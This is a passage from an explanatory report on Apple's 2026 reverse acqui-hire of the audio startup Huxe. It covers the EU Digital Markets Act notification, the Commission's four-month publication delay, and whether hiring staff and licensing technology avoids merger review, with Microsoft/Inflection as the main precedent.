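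Prompt is probably a better guide to Huxe's finances than Windsurf or Groq. Prompt and Huxe had raised almost the same amount, both were closing a consumer app, and Apple was interested in both teams. An important difference is that Prompt's deal with Apple was already under discussion when its leaders told staff the app would close, whereas Huxe announced its closure without mentioning Apple. A startup can ask for more when several companies are interested than when it has already told its users it is shutting down.

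### Why companies choose the form

Hutchinson stresses speed above the other advantages. The parties don't have to negotiate a merger agreement, and there is usually no waiting period between signing the contract and carrying it out. This doesn't settle whether competition authorities can still review the deal. In AI, a good researcher may have several offers at once, so a buyer delayed by months can lose the people it wanted. Speed can also matter to a small startup, because a team that has just shut down its product won't stay together for long without salaries.

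The larger company can also choose which of the startup's employees to hire. A company that buys a whole startup becomes responsible for everyone who works there and has to dismiss anyone it doesn't want, which involves severance pay and bad feeling. In a reverse acqui-hire, the larger company doesn't make those people an offer, and the startup has to deal with them, as Prompt's leaders did. To the employees, this looks more like passing on an unpleasant job than an efficiency.

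The startup also keeps its liabilities. In a purchase worth a few million dollars, the legal fees for checking them beforehand could be a noticeable part of the cost. Creditors may still ask a court to undo a licensing deal if the startup can't pay its debts and licensed its technology for far too little, but that is a much smaller risk than inheriting every claim against the company.

Founders also have their own reasons for making these deals. David Luan, who led Adept before he moved to Amazon, told Heath in 2025 that it was "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon to bring together enough talent and computing power. TechCrunch's *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire* also reports that he hopes to be remembered more for AI research than for an innovative deal structure. His argument is strongest for researchers who train large models, because few startups can afford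 the computers they need. Huxe's founders built an app and did not need computing on that scale.

Luan's argument explains why Amazon and the people it hired wanted the deal, but it does not answer the complaint of those left out. Startup employees often accept a lower salary in exchange for shares, expecting that everyone will get paid if the company succeeds. Hutchinson describes this as a "leave no man behind" mentality that these deals have damaged but not quite ended. If founders can get most of the reward by moving to a new job, startup shares become a worse bet for employees who join later. Startups would then have to pay higher salaries, which most cannot afford.

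Investors who joined late also have a complaint, because they paid a high price for their shares and expected the company to become more valuable. Only getting their money back, as Adept's investors did, is a poor result for people who accept that many of their investments will fail. Early investors bought more cheaply and may still make a good profit from the same fee.

Hutchinson suggests clauses that investors could demand: a preference of more than 1x, a right to hold an auction when someone proposes a reverse acqui-hire, a right to veto the deal, or a share of the founders' future earnings like the one Hollywood agents receive. These would protect investors, but some would hurt ordinary employees. In the worked example, a 2x preference would entitle the investors to the first $10 million, so they would take the entire $8 million fee and the employee with 1% would get nothing instead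 of $40,000. An auction seems more promising for her, since a higher price for the whole company would benefit all shareholders.

The Federation of American Scientists objects more broadly that these deals often hollow out the startup and so harm Silicon Valley in the long run. The concern is serious when the startup is growing and could have become a competitor. It applies only weakly to Huxe, which had already given up its product, unless it did so because of the prospect of jobs at Apple.

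Whether the complaint about unequal payouts applies to Huxe depends on what would have happened without the deal. In the invented example, the employee loses $160,000 because someone would have paid $20 million for the whole company. There is no sign that anyone made such an offer for Huxe. If Huxe would otherwise have closed with nothing to distribute, even a small license fee would have left its creditors and investors better off, and an employee without an offer from Apple would probably have lost her job anyway.

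## Why did Apple report the deal to the European Commission, and why did it appear only in October?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires companies such as Apple to tell the European Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, and Apple treated its deal with Huxe as one. The duty covers even deals far too small for an ordinary merger review. The Commission publishes a short summary of each report at least four months later. Apple sent its report on June 9, 2026, and the news came out on October 9.

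### How Apple became a gatekeeper

The reporting duty applies only to gatekeepers, which are companies that the Commission has made subject to the DMA because of the size and reach of their platforms. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes a financial test and a usage test. The financial test requires EU sales of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The usage test requires a "core platform service" that runs in at least three EU countries and has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The DMA has a fixed list of core platform service types, including app stores, operating systems, web browsers and search engines. Apple easily passes the financial test, so it has argued with the Commission mainly about which of its services count.

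The European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) made Apple a gatekeeper on September 5, 2023, for the App Store, the iPhone operating system iOS and the Safari browser. In April 2024 the Commission added the iPad's operating system, although it had slightly too few users to meet the numerical test. In February 2026 the Commission announced that it would not add Apple's advertising business or its maps (*Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026).

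Apple also challenged its gatekeeper designation in court, but the EU's General Court dismissed the challenge on July 8, 2026, a month after Apple reported the Huxe deal, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The pending case did not remove Apple's duty to report the deal, because a court challenge does not normally suspend a company's duties under the DMA. Even a complete victory would not have ended that duty, because Apple had contested the decision only for the App Store and iOS, and one remaining service, such as Safari, is enough to keep a company a gatekeeper.

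The duty to report deals applies to Apple as a whole, so Apple may have to report a deal even if it has no connection with the App Store or Safari.

### Which deals a gatekeeper has to report

Article 14 of the DMA, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 14 Obligation to inform about concentrations*, requires a gatekeeper to report an intended deal if it is a "concentration", the EU merger law term for a lasting change in who controls a business or part of one. The duty applies only if the merging companies, or the company the gatekeeper is taking over, provide digital services or "enable the collection of data".

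Huxe fits the digital part of this description well, since its app worked over the internet and read users' email and calendars. By June 9 it had provided no service for 12 days, which might exclude it under a strict reading, but Apple seems to read the rule more broadly. Apple also reported its purchases of PlasmaSolve and IC Mask Design, whose work in plasma simulation and chip layout is further from ordinary digital services than an audio app that had just closed.

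Under merger law, it is less obvious that a right to make job offers and a non-exclusive license amount to a concentration. Apple's decision to report the deal is only weak evidence that its lawyers thought they did. Reporting a deal takes modest work and does not delay it, while a gatekeeper that wrongly fails to report can face a large fine, so a careful lawyer would report a doubtful case. Apple also had a routine for such reports, since it had sent one five months earlier about its deal with Animato, which had very similar terms.

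Article 14 has no minimum price or turnover. A gatekeeper has to report a deal whether or not it must notify a competition authority under merger rules. The EU added this duty partly because the usual merger thresholds depend on sales, and a startup can become important to competition before it sells anything. Huxe gave its app away, so a test based on its sales would almost certainly have missed the deal.

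The duty to report also covers deals with companies outside Europe. Apple and Huxe are both based in California, and the public learned about their agreement from the European Commission.

The DMA's preamble gives two main reasons for collecting the reports. The Commission needs them to keep its list of gatekeepers and their services up to date, since a gatekeeper might buy a service large enough to need supervision itself. It also wants to see how competition in digital markets is changing. The Huxe report alone contributes little to either purpose, but a series of reports could show that gatekeepers were hiring the staff of many startups in the same field.

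### What Apple had to send

Under Article 14, a gatekeeper has to report a deal after concluding the agreement and before carrying it out. The article sets no deadline in days, so a company that plans to wait two months before acting on a deal can take most of that time to report it.

This rule explains the future tense of the Huxe notice, since Apple was not yet allowed to have acquired anything.

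The report must contain at least:

- the companies involved, what they do, and their annual turnover in the EU and worldwide
- the value of the deal, or an estimate of it
- a summary of the deal, including its nature and the reasons for it
- the EU countries that the deal concerns
- turnover and user numbers for any core platform services that are relevant

The Commission, unlike reporters, should therefore know what Apple paid for its rights, or at least Apple's estimate of their value. It should also have some explanation of why Apple wanted them.

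The Commission published a template for these reports on July 14, 2023, without the public consultation it had held on its template for gatekeepers' compliance reports, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission’s Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform*. In Section 1.2 of the template, the gatekeeper is asked to write a non-confidential summary of up to 500 words, which the Commission then publishes on its website.

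Apple supplied the text of the Huxe notice, and the Commission published it. The standard phrases in both the Huxe and Animato notices are Apple's. A phrase such as "certain employees" reflects how much Apple chose to tell the public, and the Commission may know more.

In its published answers to questions about the DMA, the European Commission says the public summary should give the companies' identities, their fields of activity, and the "nature and rationale" of the transaction. The Huxe summary covers all of this except the rationale. In Sobotka's Czech translation it runs to about 60 words, roughly a third of which describe Apple's own products. Apple had room for another 440 words but did not explain why it wanted Huxe's staff or technology. The Commission apparently accepted this, although one more sentence could have saved reporters much of their guessing about Podcasts and Siri.

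The gatekeeper emails the completed template to a Commission mailbox reserved for Article 14 reports and quotes the reference number assigned by the Commission. The Commission must then pass the information to the competition authorities of the EU's member countries. They can use it to ask the Commission to examine the deal under merger law, so a report can lead to a review but does not itself start one.

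The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover if it intentionally or negligently fails to report a deal or sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $416 billion, so the maximum fine on that basis would be about $4.2 billion, roughly 900 times the $4.6 million Huxe had raised from investors.

Any fine would probably be much smaller. The closest precedent comes from merger law, where the ceiling for misleading information is also 1%. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million, less than half of the maximum, for giving misleading information during the review of its WhatsApp purchase. Facebook had paid $19 billion for WhatsApp, and a mistake about a startup like Huxe would matter far less. But even a small fraction of 1% would exceed the cost of filling in the template, so Apple had good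 reason to report the deal and get the facts right.

The threat of a fine also makes the notice better evidence than an ordinary company announcement. Apple is unlikely to have described an exclusive license as non-exclusive. The notice is much weaker evidence about anything it omits, because the Commission receives the fuller version separately.

### Reporting is not asking for approval

Under EU merger law, a company that notifies the Commission of a large merger normally has to wait for permission before completing it. The Commission first has 25 working days to decide whether the deal needs a longer investigation. But a gatekeeper can go ahead as soon as it has sent an Article 14 report, which the Commission does not have to answer. Apple could have made its first job offer to a Huxe employee as early as June 9, once it had sent the report.

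By publishing the Huxe summary on its list, the Commission only made public that Apple had sent a report. It did not rule that the deal was a concentration, that it was harmless or that it complied with any other law. Scott describes the report as one of Apple's "required notifications" on "competitive transactions", which a reader could easily take to mean a merger filing. A merger filing would have been much longer and would have involved a decision.

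### Why the public had to wait

Under Article 14, the Commission must publish a list of reported acquisitions once a year. In practice, it adds entries throughout the year and treats each year's entries as the annual list. If it published them only once a year, a deal that Apple reported in June might stay secret until the following spring.

The Commission aims to publish each summary "not earlier than four months after receipt of the information". MacRumors calls this a "four-month waiting period" in its articles about Apple's deals, but four months is only a minimum. The period starts when the Commission receives the report, rather than when the companies sign. This timing is the Commission's stated practice and not a rule in Article 14, so the Commission could change it without changing the law.

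The table compares this practice with Apple's recent deals. For most of them, MacRumors gives only the month in which Apple informed the Commission, so the table shows the shortest and longest intervals that the dates allow. Four months are 120 to 123 days, depending on the months.

| Company | Apple informed the Commission | Entry public by | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| invrs.io | October 2025 | February 25, 2026 | 117 to 147 |
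| Animato | January 2026 | May 19, 2026 | 108 to 138 |
| Rabbit 3 Times | February 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 121 to 148 |
| SigScalr | March 2026 | July 13, 2026 | 104 to 134 |
| Huxe | June 9, 2026 | October 9, 2026 | 122 |

The dates for SigScalr and Rabbit 3 Times are reliable, because MacRumors wrote about SigScalr on the day its entry appeared and about Rabbit 3 Times on the Monday of the week its entry appeared. The invrs.io entry appeared in the same week as the article. For Animato, May 19 is only the day MacRumors reported the entry, which may already have been online for a while.

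All five deals are consistent with a four-month minimum, but three of them are weak evidence for it because we know only the month in which Apple reported them, and the interval could be shorter or longer than four months depending on the day. For example, the Commission published the SigScalr deal after 104 days if Apple reported it on March 31, but after 134 days if Apple reported it on March 1. The deal with Rabbit 3 Times is stronger evidence, because even a report on the last day of February would have been more than four months old by June 29. Huxe is the only deal with an exact report date, and the Commission published it exactly four months later.

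The table also shows that the Commission published each of the five entries less than five months after Apple's report. A reader can therefore use an entry's publication date to estimate when Apple sent the report, usually to within a month.

The Commission does not explain in its answers why it waits. It has to respect companies' business secrets, and a few months give companies time to complete a deal before competitors hear of it. This is especially useful in a hiring deal. If the Huxe entry had appeared in June, companies looking for audio engineers would have learned that Apple wanted Huxe's staff and that some of them might not have signed a contract yet. Those companies might have made the staff better offers. The delay protects the gatekeeper's plans, but in a hiring deal it may disadvantage the employees.

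The delay also means the list is always out of date. In early December 2026, it should contain nothing that Apple reported after early August. Mendes counted Huxe as at least the fourth AI-related deal that Apple had disclosed in 2026, but this count is based on when the deals were disclosed, not when Apple made them. Apple had told the Commission about invrs.io in October 2025, and some deals it made in the second half of 2026 will appear only in 2027.

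### What happened on June 9?

The four-month interval strongly supports Rechsteiner and Scott, who date Apple's report to June 9, over Bergmann, who dates the agreement itself to that day. The Commission counts the four months from the day it receives a report, and the Huxe entry was public on October 9. If the Commission waited the full four months, it must have received Apple's report by June 9. If the companies had instead signed on June 9 and Apple had sent its report a week later, the Commission would have published the entry a week too early. This is possible, since it only "aims" to wait four months, but it would be a strange coincidence for an early entry to appear exactly four months after the signing.

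The Commission compiles the list from gatekeepers' reports, which also suggests that each entry's date is the date of the report. MacRumors reads the dates this way for invrs.io, Rabbit 3 Times and SigScalr.

If Bergmann made a mistake, it is an easy one to make, and MacRumors may have made it too. On May 11, 2026, it reported, again from the EU's disclosures, that Apple had bought Patchflyer, the one-person company behind the color grading tool Color.io, "back in January". A report to the Commission in early January would explain both dates well, and in that case Apple may have signed the deal in December or earlier.

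Both accounts of June 9 would be correct if Apple signed the Huxe agreement and reported it that day. A company can prepare the form in advance and send it within an hour of signing. But the evidence doesn't establish that Apple did so, and June 9 is best treated as the date of Apple's report.

A gatekeeper reports an agreement after concluding it, so if Apple followed the rule, it and Huxe must have signed by June 9. The rule doesn't set an earliest date for the signing. Apple could have signed in early May, before Huxe told its users that the app would close, and waited to carry out the deal.

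A long wait seems unlikely, though, because a team without a product had reason to hurry and Apple could not start hiring under the agreement until it had reported. A signing in the two or three weeks before June 9 is more likely than one in April, but this is a guess based on incentives, not on the database. The signing could have come before or after the closure notice of May 21.

The founders' employment records could narrow this down. If Apple kept to Article 14, nobody from Huxe should have joined it under the deal before June 9. A June 15 start date for a founder would fit the rule and suggest that Apple reported the deal just before it was ready to hire. A start date in May would mean either that Apple hired that founder separately or that it began to carry out the deal too soon.

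### From the database to the news

MacRumors published the earliest known report on Friday, October 9, at 8:44 UTC (10:44 a.m. in Brussels), and described the Commission's entry as new. If the Commission kept to its four-month minimum, the entry had gone online that morning and MacRumors found it within hours.

MacRumors was probably checking the page regularly. It had already found the Animato entry in May, and in February its rival AppleInsider had first noticed that Apple had acquired Kuzu, a Canadian database company. The list is short enough for one person to follow. In 2025, the latest year with an annual count, the Commission received 36 Article 14 reports, or about three a month from all gatekeepers together (Boyce, 2026, *Rise in Big Tech deal submissions shows prevalence of AI transactions*).

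The 2025 figure was more than double that of the year before, so gatekeepers sent at most 17 reports in 2024. The Commission noted how many of the 2025 deals were in AI and that gatekeepers were "acqui-hiring" staff from startups. Gatekeepers may have made more deals, begun to report more of their hiring deals, or both. The number of gatekeepers explains little of the increase, because the Commission named six in September 2023 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and added only Booking in May 2024. Apple's report of the Huxe deal belongs to the 2026 count, which the Commission has not yet published.

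The story spread first among sites that follow Apple:

- **October 9:** After MacRumors, Rechsteiner published a German report on the Swiss site macprime about four hours later. AppleInsider also covered the deal that day. Mendes followed on 9to5Mac at 20:04 UTC.
- **October 10:** Levytam wrote about it for iClarified, shortly before midnight UTC.
- **October 11:** Scott published his article in the Foreign Policy Journal, and Sobotka published his on the Czech site Dotekománie.
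- **October 12:** Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s Huxe deal could pave the way for AI-generated podcasts*, had moved on from the terms of the deal to what Apple might make with it.

Bergmann's article came more than three weeks later, on November 4. Like Mendes, he says Huxe was at least the fourth AI-related deal of the year, so he may have worked partly from Mendes's article, though he also links to the database.

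These reports all depend on the one summary that Apple wrote. Rechsteiner, Mendes and Bergmann link to the database, Scott credits MacRumors, and Sobotka names 9to5Mac as his source but also translates the notice. None of them cites a contract, a person involved in the talks or a comment from Apple on the terms. If Apple's summary were misleading on some point, all of the reports would probably repeat the error. Their agreement about the license therefore adds little to the evidence from the notice itself, which is still quite good because of the possible fine.

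Apple told the Commission about the deal in June, as the law required, and the Commission made it public in October. Scott also writes that Apple "has disclosed" the deal, which makes it sound as if Apple chose to announce it in October, but there is no sign that Apple drew attention to it then.

### Would a US filing have revealed the deal?

US law would almost certainly not have required Apple to disclose the deal. A company listed on a US stock exchange has to announce an agreement outside its ordinary business, usually within four business days, but only if the agreement is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Huxe had raised $4.6 million in total, and Apple takes in that much in less than six minutes of average sales. Apple also does not list deals of this size in its quarterly or annual reports.

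Companies must also notify the US competition authorities before completing a large acquisition, and the basic threshold in 2026 is about $134 million. Nothing known about Huxe suggests a price near that, and a non-exclusive license does not normally count toward the threshold. Even if Apple had filed, the public would probably not have found out, because the authorities must keep these filings confidential, with a few exceptions such as published notices that they have ended a waiting period early.

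Smaller public records would not have helped much. People who follow Apple sometimes find acquisitions in the US patent office's register, where buyers can record patent purchases. But as far as the notice shows, Apple did not buy any patents from Huxe, and companies seldom register non-exclusive licenses. If Huxe dissolves, state records should show it, but they would not normally mention Apple.

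American authorities have had trouble learning about deals of this size. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that review mergers, ordered Apple and four other large technology companies to provide information about past acquisitions that they had not been required to report. It found more than 600 from the ten years to 2019. The study was done once and did not create a public list to which the Huxe deal would later have been added.

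Without the EU's list, the deal might still have come out through a former Huxe employee's LinkedIn profile or a leak. A reporter could then have learned that someone had moved to Apple, but probably not that Apple also had a license to Huxe's technology.

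## Does hiring staff and licensing technology avoid merger review?

Hiring Huxe's staff and licensing its technology probably didn't spare Apple a merger review, because Apple could almost certainly have bought the whole company without asking any competition authority for approval. Coverage of the deal suggests otherwise. Scott writes that reverse acqui-hires let large companies avoid "the level of antitrust scrutiny that an outright purchase might invite" in the United States and Europe.

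Hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying it avoids merger review only if the purchase would have triggered a review and the hiring deal does not. A competition authority can review a deal under merger law only if the deal legally counts as a merger. Companies usually have to notify the authority only if the price or their sales are large enough.

### What EU law counts as a merger

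EU merger law covers concentrations, which are lasting changes in who controls all or part of a business. Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2004), defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence". A company can gain control by buying shares or assets, "by contract or by any other means", including through a right to use another company's assets. This wording does not exclude licensing deals, because a license is a right to use something.

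The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), which explains how the Commission reads the regulation, is much narrower. The acquired assets must amount to a business that is present on a market and has its own sales. A license alone can meet this standard only if it is exclusive, at least in some territory, and the activity that produces the sales is transferred with it. The arrangement must also be lasting. The Commission has accepted contracts of eight years and of 10 to 15 years as long enough, but not a period of three years.

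An exclusive license pushes the previous seller's customers toward the new seller, whereas a non-exclusive license only adds a competitor. The Commission therefore says non-exclusive licenses cannot "constitute on their own a business to which a market turnover is attached".

Apple's license from Huxe is non-exclusive, so it cannot be a concentration by itself. But the words "on their own" leave open whether a license combined with something else could be one, and Apple also obtained a right to hire the people who wrote the code. The notice deals with staff mainly in a passage on outsourcing, where a company hands one of its departments to a supplier. For a service business, the Commission expects the transfer to include know-how, such as "the relevant personnel and intellectual property", and the means of reaching customers. The supplier need not serve outside customers immediately if it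 could do so within a start-up period. By analogy, a team hired along with a license to its old code might count as a business, at least if the new employer can already reach customers, as Apple can.

It remains unclear why Apple reported the deal under Article 14, which covers only concentrations. Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection is the best guide to how authorities treat hiring combined with a non-exclusive license.

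### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Inflection developed its own large AI model and a free chatbot called Pi, designed as a friendly companion. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?* values the whole deal at $650 million.

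The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the contracts. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists these terms:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost the entire team moved.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to the intellectual property that Inflection had at the time.
- Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
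- Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it had already given Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Some of the people Microsoft had hired would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

The support agreement shows how much Inflection depended on its former staff. The company still owned Pi, but its new employees needed help from people who now worked for Microsoft.

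#### The European Commission

The European Commission (2024) explained on September 18, 2024 why it regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a concentration. Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and Inflection had announced on the day of the deal that it would shift its focus to its "AI studio" business. The Commission considered this a structural change in the market, even though the license was non-exclusive and Inflection remained a separate company.

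The deal was too small for the EU's thresholds, and Microsoft had not notified it in any EU country. The Commission therefore turned to Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets member countries ask it to examine a smaller merger that affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. The Commission invited such requests, and seven countries sent them.

Then, on September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court held that a national authority cannot refer a merger to the Commission if it falls below that country's own thresholds. The case concerned Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, which had bought Grail, a developer of a blood test for cancer that had no sales in Europe. The Commission had reviewed the purchase on a referral and prohibited it. Illumina spun off Grail as a listed company in June 2024 and lost billions of dollars on its investment,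 according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024).

All seven countries withdrew their requests about Inflection. The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that the deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds and that ACM did not yet have the power to assess smaller deals. The Commission's case failed because the deal was too small, even though the Commission considered the hiring and licensing arrangement a concentration. It closed the matter without a decision, so no court has tested that view.

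#### Germany

Germany's Bundeskartellamt looked at the deal next. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* notes that until recently the authority did not think it could examine direct hiring under merger law. The authority's press release of November 29, 2024, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, announced a different view, that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection by hiring almost all its staff and obtaining the right to use its main intellectual property.

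German law has a test for startups that are valuable but sell little. It covers deals worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. The Inflection deal exceeded that value, but the Bundeskartellamt dropped the case because it found that Pi had too few German users.

#### The United Kingdom

Of the three authorities, only the CMA completed a review. It first asked whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which UK law defines as the activities of a business or part of them. A company that only takes on workers and equipment it could have found on the open market acquires "bare assets", which UK merger law is not meant to cover.

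Microsoft argued that it had only hired staff and licensed technology from Inflection. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to resign and accept its offer, that no minimum number had to accept, and that some stayed or went elsewhere. It said it had taken the license only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, and that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone.

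The CMA disagreed. Microsoft had gained a team with existing projects, shared know-how and established ways of working, and the team continued its consumer AI work there. Microsoft could not have obtained this by hiring engineers one at a time. The CMA saw the team as the core of the business because AI technology goes out of date quickly unless skilled people keep developing it. It concluded that hiring such a team could be a merger even without a license.

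The employees' freedom to refuse was a strong argument, but Microsoft made its offers only after Inflection had agreed, for money, not to sue over them. Employers do not ordinarily pay a competitor for permission to recruit its staff.

Inflection's sales were too low for the UK's turnover test. The CMA could still review the deal because Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of the UK supply of chatbots. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites and counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. That gave a combined share of 60–70%, of which Inflection's Pi contributed no more than 5 percentage points.

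The CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024. Pi had few users and struggled to keep them, and competitors could easily copy its features if customers came to value them.

All three authorities treated the deal as a merger. None stopped it, but their reasons for allowing it would have applied equally to an outright purchase. Buying Inflection's shares would not have given the company more sales in the EU or more users in Germany, or made Pi a stronger competitor in Britain.

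### Was the Huxe deal a concentration?

Apple's deal with Huxe is much less clearly a merger than Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The authorities looked at Inflection after its team had moved, whereas the Huxe notice shows only that Apple could make offers to certain employees. Control requires only the possibility of influence, but under the Commission's notice that possibility has to be effective, and Apple cannot make anyone accept a job. The deal would resemble Microsoft's if Apple hired most of the team, but hiring one or two engineers would be hard to distinguish from ordinary recruitment.

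Huxe, a free app, also had no customers left when Apple reported the deal. The Commission found a concentration in the case of Pi, which was also free, although a strict reading of its notice could exclude a closed, free app for having neither a market presence nor sales. UK law is more flexible about gaps in trading. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a finding that the Channel Tunnel's owner had acquired an enterprise when it bought SeaFrance's ferries, months after SeaFrance had stopped sailing.

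Why Huxe closed also matters. If it had run out of money or ideas, its app was leaving the market anyway. But if the team stopped work on the app to join Apple, the deal itself removed a product, much as Inflection changed direction on the day its founders left. The published dates do not show which happened.

Apple's lawyers would have known more about the closure, but when they had to decide whether to send a report, they may not have known how many people would accept Apple's offers. The Commission had already said publicly that hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive license can together amount to a concentration.

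Apple therefore most likely reported the deal out of caution, given the Inflection precedent. This also fits Apple's habits. By May 2025, Comte had counted six reports by Apple of AI-related acquisitions since December 2023.

The full contract may also give Apple more than the public summary shows. If Huxe promised never to relaunch its app, for example, the deal would look more like a takeover. But the report makes sense without hidden terms.

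### Would an outright purchase of Huxe have needed approval?

Suppose that Apple had bought all of Huxe's shares, so that nobody could dispute that the deal was a merger. The main thresholds would have applied as follows:

| Where | When companies must notify | Huxe |
|---|---|---|
| EU | At least two of the companies each have EU sales above €250 million, or above €100 million under an alternative test with further conditions | No subscription revenue |
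| United States | The deal is worth more than $133.9 million (2026 basic threshold) | Had raised $4.6 million |
| Germany, for targets with low sales | The deal is worth more than €400 million and the target has substantial German operations | Had raised $4.6 million |

The EU test depends on sales, so neither Apple's size nor the deal's price would have helped to meet it. Huxe had raised a total of $4.6 million from investors. Even if it had sold that much in subscriptions in Europe in a year, its sales would have been less than a twentieth of the lower threshold.

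The US test depends mainly on the value of the deal, which is unknown. A price above the $133.9 million threshold is very unlikely. That is about 29 times what Huxe had raised, and although a successful startup can be worth that much, Huxe had closed its only app. If its investors had received a fifth of the company for their $4.6 million, they would have valued it at $23 million, just over a sixth of the threshold.

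The UK does not generally require companies to notify mergers, but the CMA can choose to review them. Since October 2025, Apple has also had a special duty to tell the CMA before it buys a substantial shareholding in a company with UK links for £25 million or more. The form of a deal could matter because this duty covers shares, not job offers. But buying Huxe's shares might not have triggered the duty either, since £25 million is about seven times what Huxe had raised.

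Some authorities can examine deals below the usual thresholds. Italy's competition authority can call in certain small mergers, and in 2024 it referred Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai to the European Commission, which approved it. ICC Sweden's *Illumina judgment and implications* (2024) notes that Luxembourg could still refer small mergers because it had no merger rules of its own. It adds that a national authority could challenge a small merger as an abuse of a dominant position, which the EU's highest court had confirmed in Towercast.

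An authority would need a reason to use its call-in or referral powers on a startup that had already closed. Apple could not have used the form of the deal to avoid those powers, since the Commission's view of Inflection applies to them too. So an outright purchase would almost certainly not have needed approval in the EU, the United States, Germany or the UK, and it is very unlikely that an authority would have intervened anyway.

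### How much can avoidance explain?

The argument that hiring staff and licensing technology avoids merger review is strongest for expensive deals in the United States. A company that bought Windsurf for $2.4 billion would have had to notify the authorities and normally wait 30 days before completing the purchase. The US law that requires this covers purchases of shares and assets, but it does not treat employees as assets, nor normally a non-exclusive license. Google could therefore expect to skip both the filing and the wait by hiring Windsurf's leaders and licensing its code.

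But a deal can be illegal even if it avoids the filing. US law forbids mergers of any size that may substantially lessen competition, and the authorities can investigate one that nobody had to report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid a review. Avoiding the filing still helps the companies, because the team may already have moved by the time an authority learns of the deal from the news.

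The argument is weaker for the EU, where the basic thresholds depend on sales, so Scott's claim about the two continents is about half right. Many AI startups, including Inflection, are worth billions before they sell much in Europe, so a company can often buy one outright without notifying the Commission.

Avoiding merger review explains very little about the Huxe deal, because buying the company would not have triggered a review. Apple acquired PlasmaSolve and IC Mask Design by buying their shares, which shows that it does not avoid ordinary acquisitions on principle. The practical advantages of hiring staff and licensing technology, such as leaving behind the company's debts and choosing whom to hire, explain the deal better.

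Merger review may have influenced the Huxe deal indirectly. If lawyers first developed this kind of contract for deals that faced a real risk of review, companies may now use it for small deals because it is familiar and quick. In that case, concern about review would help explain why the form exists, but not why Apple chose it for Huxe. The best evidence would be Apple's internal discussion of a possible purchase, and none has become public.

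### What regulators have said and changed

American officials have mostly expressed concern without changing which deals companies must report. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study warning that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers. A year later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at acqui-hires to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review. That scrutiny makes an investigation of a large deal more likely, but it does not require companies to report non-exclusive licenses.

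The Justice Department, which shares the job of reviewing mergers, reportedly examined Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. According to *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026), Google hired the two founders and 30 of the 130 employees and paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive license. The remaining employees own and run the company, which kept its chatbot service but no longer develops its own AI models because it cannot afford to. A simple rule based on the share of employees who move would probably miss this deal, even though the market lost a developer of models.

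The European Commission rewrote its merger guidelines in 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) says one aim of the spring draft was to tighten the rules for acquisitions by dominant companies. Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026) reports that the final version, adopted on December 7, applies to deals notified after January 1, 2027, and includes what it calls a shield to protect innovation.

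These guidelines help the Commission decide whether a merger it is reviewing would harm competition. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* explains that the draft left the legal test for prohibiting a merger unchanged. The sales thresholds are in the Merger Regulation, which guidelines cannot amend. The European Commission's *Mergers Notices and Guidelines* still lists the 2008 notice as its guide to what counts as a concentration. A deal like Huxe's would therefore most likely never reach the stage at which the new guidelines apply.

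### Should the rules be tighter?

The main argument for tighter rules is that a deal can harm competition in the same way however it is structured. Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt, described acqui-hires as a way to move a company's "competitive potential" to the buyer through its skilled employees. If a promising competitor loses its team, customers lose a possible alternative even though the company still legally exists.

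Consumer groups think the EU is already too permissive with ordinary mergers. Barbini and Renié (2026) argue in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, a post on the blog of the European consumer organization BEUC, that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the gap between prices and costs. If they are right, authorities should worry more about letting harmful deals through. But an average across all mergers is weak evidence about small hiring deals, many of which involve a startup that is about to shut down anyway.

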